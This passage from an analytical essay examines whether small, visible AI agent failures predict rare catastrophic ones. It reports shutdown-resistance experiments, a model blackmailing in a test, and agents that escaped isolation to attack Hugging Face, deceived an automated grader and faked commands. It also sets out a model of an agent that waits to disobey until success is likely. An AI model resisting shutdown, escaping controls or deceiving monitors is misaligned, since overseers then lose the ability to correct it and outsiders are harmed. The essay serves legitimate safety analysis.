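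A critic of Wentworth's essay thought nothing in it could justify its confidence, and described a middle range of cases in which early research finds specific failures and leads to better techniques. Anthropic's sandbox results give the critic some support. Misuse fell sharply on a measure that most customers never see, even though escaping the sandbox would often have helped the agent finish its task. Developers can evidently train against faults that users might reward. But Anthropic tracks this measure itself, so Wentworth's argument applies to it too.

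### Telling a repair from a hidden fault

Developers can check a repair by measuring something that the training did not reward. For ignored stop orders, a developer could compare the number of complaints with the number of processes that system logs show still running after an order. If both numbers fell by 90 per cent, the repair would probably be real. If complaints fell that much but the number of running processes barely changed, the failures would only have become harder for users to notice.

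A developer can also test the repaired agent in situations unlike any in its training, without showing them to the people doing the repair. An agent trained on frozen databases might face frozen payments, or an order to stop that arrives when the task is nearly done. A patch will probably fail such a test. The developer needs to turn off limits on what the agent can reach during the test, because they can make an agent with bad dispositions look safe. Anthropic ran its sandbox test without its products' usual safeguards for this reason.

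Developers need a separate experiment to measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. They could run each scenario twice, once with signs that it is a test and once with as few as possible, and compare the results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of this effect. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43 per cent of its automated audit transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. If the model still behaved well without that awareness, it would be much stronger evidence that its disposition had changed.

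The comparison should also go back further than the previous model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively accepts Anthropic's judgement that misalignment risk remains low. But Anthropic bases its case on what has changed since the last model, and he fears that reviewers will dismiss each small change in turn. If ten successive releases each made a hidden fault 10 per cent more common, every increase would look minor, but the fault would end up about 2.6 times as common.

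## Whether common small failures predict rare severe ones

The fifth step in the argument assumes that small and severe correction failures share causes, so a developer who reduces the small ones in everyday use also reduces the severe ones in high-stakes situations.

Suppose a product has 1,000 small correction failures a year, 900 because stop messages arrive late and 100 because the model puts its task ahead of the order to stop. Fixing the late messages cuts complaints about small failures by 90 per cent, whatever causes the severe ones. If ten severe failures have the same mix of causes, the fix also prevents nine of them, but if eight of the ten come from the model's priorities, it prevents only two.

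The best reason to expect small and severe failures to share causes is that identical copies of one model do many jobs, from sorting someone's email to managing a company's payments. If training has left the model with a tendency to finish tasks even when that means disobeying instructions, every copy has that tendency, and removing it should help in all of those jobs.

However, behaviour also depends on the situation. An agent stopped near the end of a month-long task loses much more work than one stopped just after opening an inbox. A high-stakes agent may have permissions that turn a harmless fault into a disaster. It may also work under closer supervision, which can prevent failures but also hide a tendency to misbehave when unsupervised.

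High stakes might make an agent more obedient. People usually argue that agents will resist shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal. David Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have many goals, including human welfare, and that a catastrophe would set many of them back. Such an agent could ignore an order to stop editing a spreadsheet but obey one that would prevent a disaster.

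### Heinrich's triangle

Safety engineers have argued about a similar assumption for almost a century. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, studied more than 75,000 accident reports. In 1931 he proposed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. He concluded that companies could reduce major accidents by reducing minor ones.

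According to *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle*, the accident triangle implies that serious and minor accidents have similar risk factors. British railways, German industry and Australian mines study minor accidents and near misses (events that could have caused severe harm but did not) to find weaknesses in their systems.

The ratio of minor to serious injuries varies widely between studies. In 1966 Frank Bird analysed 1.7 million reports and found ten minor injuries for every serious one, while a 1991 study of work in confined spaces found 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Heinrich's files have been lost, so nobody can check his figures.

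Even a stable ratio would not show that minor and severe failures share a cause. A city might have 30 bicycle thefts for every house fire, year after year, but better bicycle locks would not prevent fires. Similarly, if workers mostly hurt themselves by slipping and refineries mostly explode because of faulty equipment, better flooring will reduce injuries without preventing explosions. Martin Anderson and Michael Denkl argued in 2010 that this had happened in the oil and gas industry. Minor accidents had fallen significantly, but deaths had stopped falling, which Anderson and Denkl blamed on the industry's focus on minor accidents.

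### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a processing unit after maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) explains that they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled. The liquid escaped through relief valves and shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

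Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told BP's head of refining that their injury rate was the "best ever". But escapes of hazardous material from equipment had risen 52 per cent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP recorded these escapes but did not use them to manage safety. Its senior executives decided against intervening further at Texas City because injury rates had improved.

Three workers died at BP's Texas City refinery in 2004, but the company's injury rate counted a death the same as any other recordable injury, so the deaths had little effect on it. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later examined BP's American refineries. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's (2007) summary, the panel found that reliance on injury data had created "a false sense of confidence" about the risk of major accidents.

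### A narrower triangle

Other small failures at Texas City did point towards the explosion. Flammable material had escaped from the same vent stack in eight earlier serious incidents, only two of which led to a safety investigation. Over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the errors in the last startup were more serious than the earlier ones but similar in kind.

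This supports a narrower version of Heinrich's idea, in which small failures predict severe ones that develop in the same way. Other research gives the triangle some support. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites work by Marshall and colleagues that used statistical methods to confirm Heinrich's theory for workplace accidents. *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* cites several studies in which investigating near misses and acting on them reduced later serious accidents. Companies that take near misses seriously may also be better run in other ways, which may explain part of the reduction.

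The oil and chemical industries have since changed what they measure. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes a 2010 standard that sets out separate indicators for the risk of fires, explosions and leaks. The Board has criticised the standard for not considering whether its indicators have enough statistical power, and for leaving out many likely warning signs, such as leaks that stayed small because the control systems worked.

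An agent's attempts to cross explicit limits are probably a better warning of severe failures than the total number of complaints. If an agent tries to delete a live database and its sandbox blocks the command, nobody loses data or complains, but the attempt resembles a severe failure more closely than an ignored formatting request does. Most of the serious damage that Tang and colleagues found also involved crossing such a limit. Customers may never see the blocked attempts, so a developer has to look for them in its logs.

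### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explains in *low stakes alignment* when learning from mistakes is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if any small group of decisions matters little and only the system's average behaviour over a long period is important. That period must be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system. The system must also be unable to corrupt its training or seize resources before people can correct it.

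Under these conditions, developers don't need to anticipate every difficult case. When people start using the system for something new, it may do badly until the developers retrain it on the new cases, but its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

Christiano also gives a mathematical version. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the delay before the system can learn from a decision (measured in further decisions), and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of

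ρ × k × √T

Dividing by T limits the average loss per decision to a constant times ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. Suppose a decision can cost at most $10, retraining lags by 100 decisions, and the constant is 1. The limit is then $1 per decision after a million decisions and 10 cents after 100 million.

If a single decision can destroy a $1 billion plant, the same formula gives a limit of $100 million per decision after a million decisions. That limit is too high to be a useful guarantee, and the plant may be destroyed before any retraining.

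Even when stakes are low, the guarantee has conditions. The proof covers only relatively simple learning problems (those with "convex" losses), and Christiano relies on informal reasons for expecting something similar from neural networks. Developers also need a good way to score decisions, which they lack when a fault is hidden. Christiano warns that low-stakes decisions can still add up to disaster if the world deteriorates in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

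Market pressure works like slow retraining, with complaints as the data and k as the delay before a repair. OpenClaw's developers took about a day to lengthen their list of stop phrases, which was fast enough because a day's worth of deleted email is a tolerable loss. One commenter on Christiano's essay now considers the low-stakes problem close to solved, but the fifth step concerns the other part of the problem, which Christiano calls "handling catastrophes".

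### Palisade's shutdown experiment

Real high-stakes corrections are too rare to provide much data, so researchers have simulated shutdowns to test how models respond. The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Thorstad describes the version that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, which it could do by interfering with the shutdown script.

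OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told that the instruction applied even if it interrupted the task, and 2 per cent of the time when told that it took priority over "literally any other instruction".

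Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that unclear instructions explain most of this behaviour. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with a stricter measure that counted anything except immediately running the shutdown command as a failure. With the original instructions, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. When the instructions warned Gemini that it might have to shut down and must allow it, compliance rose to 84 per cent. When they also stated that shutdown took precedence and explained how to comply, compliance reached 100 per cent.

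Gemini still complied every time when the researchers told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, or when the order came after it had finished the maths. Google DeepMind therefore sees the results more as evidence of "accident risk", meaning harm that nobody intends, than of a model pursuing its own agenda. Palisade's researchers had not claimed to find a survival instinct either, and they agree that much of the resistance comes from something like a drive to finish the task.

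By the rule of three, a perfect score over 1,000 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns, even if the wording and the task never change. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own test, they worked less well than DeepMind's wording.

The two sides disagree about how the model would behave in other situations. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that a model that blocks its own shutdown to finish a task is reasoning in exactly the way people fear. An explicit instruction may override that reasoning about shutdown, but the model could still find other harmful shortcuts. One of the researchers replied that the model had been following an instruction to solve maths problems, so its behaviour was no evidence of a general drive to preserve itself. If the researcher is right, clear instructions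 could also prevent severe failures, provided that someone anticipates the conflict and writes them. If the commenter is right, clear instructions would stop particular failures without changing the reasoning behind them.

Thorstad thinks the experiment is weak evidence about catastrophes, because the task involved no significant harm, this was a single study of a single task, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer came from one model. He also cites Google DeepMind's success with still clearer wording. He is arguing against people who infer from such experiments that future AI systems will resist shutdown when their actions would be catastrophic. But a model's willingness to abandon a maths problem is equally weak evidence that it would obey in an emergency.

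### Larger tests in 2026

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (*ShutdownMod*, 2026) tested obedience in a wider range of settings. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway, inserted an order to stop and had a model respond. They used six versions of the order, including a plain "Stop now" and others that gave a reason, such as a cancelled task or an emergency elsewhere in the company. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its authorised operator.

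The researchers ran 63,000 such tests on seven models, using recordings from three sources. The overall failure rate was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix; 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, the collection of real developers' sessions. The last column of the table comes from a smaller experiment in which the models could not check who had sent the order.

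| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% | 23.0% |

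These results give the shared-cause assumption some support. Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi had the three highest failure rates on both Terminal-Bench and SWE-chat, as one would expect if a model's dispositions persist across jobs. But Qwen failed on about one in 100 orders on SWE-bench and almost 12 in 100 on Terminal-Bench, so a developer who had tested it only on SWE-bench would have greatly underestimated its rate on Terminal-Bench. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the researchers delivered the orders and scored the replies. Still, all three collections consist of software work, and moving to a power station would be a much bigger change than moving between them.

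In 61 per cent of the failures on SWE-chat, the model refused even after confirming that the order was genuine. In one test, Kimi verified a shutdown order and then asked to postpone the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Unfinished work was a common reason for refusing, as it was in Palisade's experiment.

Without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose from zero to 23 per cent. Refusing to stop may sometimes be sensible then, because the order could come from an attacker. When Biyani and colleagues hid false stop orders in files that the agents read, Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one. A developer who responds to complaints by training an agent to obey anything that looks like a stop order could therefore make the agent easier to sabotage. A false stop order that wastes an afternoon in an office could cause a disaster in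 a hospital or a power station.

Models may also find a genuine emergency suspicious. On Terminal-Bench, the message about an emergency elsewhere in the company had a failure rate of 6.1 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for all orders, and models that disobeyed it usually questioned whether it was authentic. But on SWE-chat, another message demanding an "emergency halt" had a failure rate of only 0.4 per cent.

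The experiment measured only how a model replied to an order. It did not test whether the model would try to prevent the order, or whether it would resist in order to pursue goals it had learned in training. Those possibilities matter more for catastrophes than reluctance to abandon a bug fix. *The Law of Stop* (2026) makes the related point that earlier shutdown experiments establish that resistance is possible but not that it is common.

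### When the model suspects a test

Small failures in tests are a poor guide to severe failures in use if a model behaves differently when it thinks the situation is real. Anthropic found signs of this in 2025, when it repeated the blackmail test but asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the scenario was real. Claude blackmailed the manager in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the scenario was real and in 6.5 per cent of the runs in which it said the scenario was a test.

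Claude sorted the runs itself, so the comparison was not a proper experiment on belief. Whatever made a run seem real may also have made blackmail seem more useful. The results are also out of date. In the main ShutdownMod tests, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol disobeyed no more than 0.3 per cent of orders in any setting, and Anthropic's newer models rarely misused what they found outside a sandbox. These tests differ from the blackmail scenario, so they don't measure how much the models have improved on it.

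Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a study that recreated the conditions of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, describes a run in which the model GLM 5.2 concluded that it was in an artificial test and so tried creative hacks that went beyond its task. During the real break-in, OpenAI's agents had recognised that they were in a well-known public test, but the systems they entered were real. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini often wondered whether getting around the shutdown was the real puzzle. It did so in a third of the runs in which it failed to comply under the original instructions, and in 89 per cent of the failures after a warning.

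Biyani and colleagues used real developers' sessions to try to make their tests harder to recognise. They had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, about the same as the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. Inserting the stop order raised the SWE-chat average from 0.43 to 0.79. The models under test might also rely on different clues from the two models that judged the transcripts.

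High-stakes tests are harder to disguise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that developers have probably not yet deployed models on many of the tasks where the worst risks arise, so the task alone can suggest to a model that it is being tested. A researcher can replay thousands of real coding sessions, but there may be no real sessions of an agent running a power station.

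### How much of the loss a clean record can miss

Even if small and severe failures have the same causes, a record of small losses could give a poor estimate of total losses, because a few severe failures may account for much of the total.

A Pareto distribution is a simple way to describe losses that are usually small and occasionally enormous. If the smallest possible loss is m, the chance that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is

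(m/x)ᵅ

The number α is the tail index, and a lower value makes very large losses more common. Take a minimum loss of $100 and a tail index of 1.1. This index is an assumption chosen for illustration, not an estimate from agent failures. The chance that a failure costs more than $100,000, or 1,000 times the minimum, is

(1/1,000)¹·¹ ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000. For any Pareto distribution with α above 1, the average loss is α/(α − 1) times the minimum, which is 11 times in this case. The average failure therefore costs $1,100. The same multiple applies above any threshold, so failures that cost more than $100,000 cost $1.1 million on average. One in 2,000 failures at $1.1 million each adds about $550 to the average, which is half of the $1,100.

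The result depends heavily on the tail index:

| Tail index | Failures that cost over 1,000 times the minimum | Their share of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |

Real losses also have an upper limit. If no failure could cost more than $100 million, the share at an index of 1.1 would fall from half to about a third. But very uneven losses are not unusual. In Romanosky's study of cyber incidents, the average cost was about 35 times the median, compared with about six times in this example.

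A buyer who looks at 1,000 past failures has about a 61 per cent chance of finding none that cost more than $100,000. The average loss in such a record would be about $550, half the true average. Half of all failures would cost less than $190, so most customers would experience only minor annoyances. If the developer prevented every failure that costs less than $100,000, it would eliminate 1,999 of every 2,000 failures and almost all complaints, but half of the expected loss would remain.

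## Failures that happen once or end the chance to learn

Market pressure works on failures that people have already seen, and it works best on those that keep happening. It works poorly on unique failures and on catastrophic ones, for different reasons.

Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's records to a new system when a power cut takes down half the network. A deputy administrator orders it to stop, using an account the agent has never seen, but it carries on. Nobody can say how often agents fail in this situation, because it has arisen only once.

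Developers can still learn from the parts of a one-time failure that recur elsewhere. Agents often receive orders from unfamiliar accounts, and networks often fail in the middle of a task, so a developer can test for both. But if each happens in one run in 1,000, the developer can't assume that both happen together in only one run in a million. A power cut could take down the network and also force someone to send an order from an unfamiliar account, which would make the combination far more common. Testing the two separately also doesn't show what an agent does when they happen together.

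A catastrophic failure may be repeatable, but the first instance can destroy something that learning requires. If an agent bankrupts a customer, that customer can't switch to a rival seller, but other customers can read about the case. If the damages bankrupt the seller, other sellers can still learn. Learning stops altogether only if the failure leaves nobody able to correct the agents, which is what people who worry about very capable AI have in mind.

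### An agent that waits

Ordinary use would provide no warning at all if an agent obeyed until disobedience was likely to succeed. Suppose an agent has an aim that its owners would remove if they knew about it. It gains G if it disobeys successfully and loses L if people catch it and retrain it. If its chance of success is q, disobeying pays only when

qG > (1 − q)L

or, rearranged, when q is greater than L/(G + L). If getting caught costs nine times as much as success is worth, the agent does best to wait until its chance of success is above 90 per cent.

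If an agent resists correction only when it is likely enough to succeed, it will obey every time while people can easily shut it down. Ten million runs without a failure would then put no limit on how often it would resist when it had a good chance of success. The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble the situation of interest, but in all ten million the agent had a reason to obey that it would lack in that situation.

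Large-scale deployment would expose a less capable version of this agent. Suppose that in one run in 100,000 it wrongly concludes that its chance of success is above 90 per cent. At a million runs a day, it would make about ten attempts a day, and many would fail where someone could see them. A more capable agent would misjudge its chances less often, so it could have fewer visible failures even though it was more dangerous.

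### The "first critical try"

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that developers must get the essentials right on the "first critical try", the first time an AI is capable enough for a failure to kill everyone. He accepts that they can learn a lot from weaker systems, and that people could solve the problem with unlimited attempts. In a 2025 book, he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't reach once it has left.

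MIRI's *The Problem* gives a fuller version of the argument, which needs four premises:

1. At some level of capability, a single failure can end people's ability to correct AI.
2. An AI at that level will have aims that conflict with correction.
3. Work on weaker systems will not have exposed and fixed the problem.
4. Developers will have no other way to find it, such as by examining the model's internal workings.

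MIRI supports the second premise with the usual argument that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, and Thorstad's objection to that argument applies here too. MIRI adds that an AI is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal, so it would also treat retraining as an obstacle.

A problem can stay hidden without any deception. MIRI thinks many problems don't arise until an AI is capable enough to have dangerous options. An agent that has never had the chance to seize control of a company has not yet shown whether it would. Deception would make such problems even harder to find, and MIRI warns that an AI can "behave in docile ways when convenient, without actually being docile".

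MIRI acknowledges some progress on another way of finding the problem, reading models' internal activity, but thinks researchers still understand very little of that activity. It also fears, as Wentworth does, that training against visible faults will hide them.

However, MIRI expects some early warnings. It writes that the first AIs to plot against their evaluators will be fairly bad at it, and that some observers will wrongly conclude the behaviour is harmless. MIRI and its critics therefore disagree less about whether warnings will come than about whether people will respond properly and whether fixes that work on weak systems will also work on strong ones.

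### The reply that smaller failures come first

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that everything will depend on one decisive test. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations will not trust an AI system with important decisions until it has performed reliably on less important ones, where a system that misinterprets its instructions would fail. They favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from failures, over drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control.

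An agent that waits would pass the earlier trials, so the reply also needs some reason to expect a visible attempt before the decisive one. Narayanan offered one in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate with Ajeya Cotra, who studies how people might lose control of advanced AI. He expected AI to progress fairly continuously, which would let society build an "immune system" by dealing with smaller versions of each problem. He said that if no early warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had not measured the right things.

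Cotra agreed that it would be much safer if harms first appeared in smaller forms. She worried that companies would use their best systems mainly for their own AI research, leaving the outside world with little preparation for a very capable AI. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed AI has to learn much of what it needs through real use. But he said that evidence of companies deferring to AI on a wide range of internal decisions would substantially change his views.

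In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project disputes their view that advanced AI will spread slowly and expects a profound jump in capabilities. Speed matters because repairs take time. If each round of failure and repair takes six months, developers get twenty rounds if agents take ten years to go from a nuisance to a serious danger, but only two if agents take one year.

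### What happened at Hugging Face

The cybersecurity tests of 2026 are the best evidence so far on whether lesser attempts come before a serious one. OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into practice software and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and offline, but they found a way to leave each other messages on a shared server and then to reach the internet.

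Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents worked together and that 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it, but they believed that an automated grader would also check their method. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check their method, so the attack did not raise their scores.

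These agents got around controls meant to keep them offline. This was closer to breaking a standing restriction than to the simplest kind of correction failure, since nobody had ordered them to stop. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", and some others refused to take part.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that the company went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity inside its network, and a day later it connected the two cases.

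OpenAI had missed several chances to act sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents exchanging messages through the shared server. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the server. OpenAI repaired it, removed the access it knew the agents had gained and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face within a week.

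OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had not been monitoring these tests that way.

### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic's models already had internet access because of a configuration error, although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped after identifying the target as real. In the remaining case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abandon its task.

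The internal model may have stopped by luck. When Anthropic reran it from points in the same record, it continued the attack in most of the runs.

| Case | Date of break-in | Who noticed first | When the developer linked it to its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face | 20 July |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April 2026 onwards | Anthropic, searching old records | 24 July |
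| Anthropic's fourth case | January 2026 | Anthropic, preparing records for METR | August |

Customers of the two AI companies reported none of the five cases. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data or its products, so those customers had nothing to notice. The victims were outsiders, and they did not always notice either. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure, the two that the company had reached had not detected anything. The January case went undiscovered for about seven months.

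### How the reply fares

The cases partly support Narayanan. The agents made lesser attempts first, without waiting until they were nearly certain to succeed. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that the attack did no major damage to Hugging Face's systems or customers. The developers also changed their practices before anything worse happened. OpenAI paused some of its training and now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in tests like these, while Anthropic added tests based on its own cases.

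The early signs at OpenAI also fit his remark about measurement. They existed for weeks, but the leaders responsible for responding did not understand them. Gradual progress provides smaller failures to learn from but does not ensure that anyone examines them or stops the test.

The market argument is weaker here because the warnings did not come from products in ordinary use. An internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the damage, which resembles the situation Cotra had worried about a year earlier. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding program used in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. These safeguards protect customers, but they also make ordinary use much less informative about what the model would do without them.

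Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never run a security exercise that combined conflicting evidence about whether the systems were real with a task that had no solution within the permitted area. Each condition was foreseeable, but unique failures are difficult because they can come from untested combinations of foreseeable conditions.

The Mythos 5 case also partly supports MIRI's doubts about detection. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the attack because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

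Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases, so they are still very different from a case in which an agent waits for the right opportunity to misbehave.

### Cotra's warning

Cotra helped investigate the OpenAI case for METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes work at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. In Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), Cotra said the case "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get for loss of control".

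Her reason was that the agents were sophisticated enough to carry out a long and difficult attack but did not try to hide it from people. They did try to fool the automated grader. In about 7 per cent of the records Cotra and her colleagues studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. She thinks future agents will pay more attention to human observers, perhaps because training will include more human judgement. Such agents might set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, use its computers and corrupt the training of later models. The attack on an outside company forced the matter into public view, but nothing would force a hidden internal operation into view, and the agents could defeat an investigation by tampering with records.

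Cotra also wrote that, compared with the cheating people knew about six months earlier, the case felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and her argument about visibility does not depend on it. There is already some evidence that the public hears only part of what happens. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that independent researchers have found further incidents that they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet.

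Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks talk of rogue machines distracts from the company's responsibility. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that basic engineering practices would have prevented the attack. She may well be right about that, since agents on a properly isolated computer could not have reached Hugging Face. But isolation would not have changed the agents' tendency to look for a way out. If she is right, the market argument also looks weaker, because commercial pressure had failed to produce even basic precautions.

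### Why prices understate a catastrophe that people foresee

Even if buyers and investors knew the exact risk of a catastrophe, prices would not fully reflect it, because much of the harm would fall on people who neither bought nor sold the agent. Suppose an agent's failure would cost the company using it $1 million and everyone else $99 million. A company that considers only its own losses would pay 1 per cent of what preventing that failure is worth.

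Liability law is meant to correct this by making whoever is responsible pay for the rest, but a firm can't pay more than it owns. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. He argued that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care or buy insurance.

Take a seller with $10 billion in assets whose agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year:

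$1 trillion × 1/1,000 = $1 billion

The seller can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. On financial grounds alone, it would not spend $20 million a year to eliminate the risk, even though doing so would be worth fifty times the cost.

Share prices have the same limit, because the shareholders of a company worth $10 billion lose everything whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $1 trillion. Insurance can raise the amount available to victims, but insurers cap their payments and have limited assets, and the worst disasters would leave no court to award damages.

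### Charging for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts make AI developers pay for such risks in advance. If an AI system caused harm that its developer could afford to pay for, but the incident could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil would not require either in these cases.

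Suppose the seller in the example has ten near misses a year, each with $1 million of actual damage. To make it bear the full $1 billion of expected harm, courts would have to add about $100 million to each award. The seller would then have a strong reason, before the disaster, to spend $20 million on removing the risk.

One objection is that courts would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If a jury put the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the added damages would be $1 million per case. At 1 in 100, they would be $1 billion.

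The US Constitution may also limit such awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they are a hundred times as large. But the court has sometimes considered harm that might have happened, and in 1993 it upheld a punitive award 526 times the actual damages.

A more practical difficulty in the cybersecurity cases is that somebody has to sue. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into learned of it only because Anthropic searched its own records and told them. A developer would have good reason not to search if each discovery could cost it $100 million. Lawmakers could require developers to examine their records and report what they find, or courts could reduce the damages for those that come forward. Neither change would help with an agent that gives no sign of trouble before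 the decisive attempt, because there would be no near miss to charge the developer for.

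## Failures whose harm appears long after the sale

Suppose a company tells its agent never to send customer records outside the company. In March the agent sends some out while finishing a report, and in September a fraudster uses them. For six months nobody has any harm to complain about, and in that time the agent may have broken the same rule at many other companies.

The backlog of such failures equals the number per day multiplied by the delay. Take the illustrative figures used earlier, ten million sessions a day and one failure in a million, and assume that the harm takes 180 days to appear:

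10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 180 = 1,800

About 1,800 failures accumulate before anyone sees the first harm, compared with about ten if the harm appeared after a day. If use of the agent doubles steadily over the 180-day delay, the total is about 2,600. Repairing the agent on day 180 prevents new failures, but the old ones keep causing harm for another six months unless someone finds and reverses them.

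The developer may not hear of the first harm immediately, either. If only 0.3 per cent of cases become public, as in the earlier illustration, the first public report will take about another 33 days on average, during which 330 more failures will occur.

### Harm that resembles something common

Delay also makes it harder to work out what caused the harm. When a fraudster is found with customer records, the records could have come from a supplier, a careless employee or an old break-in.

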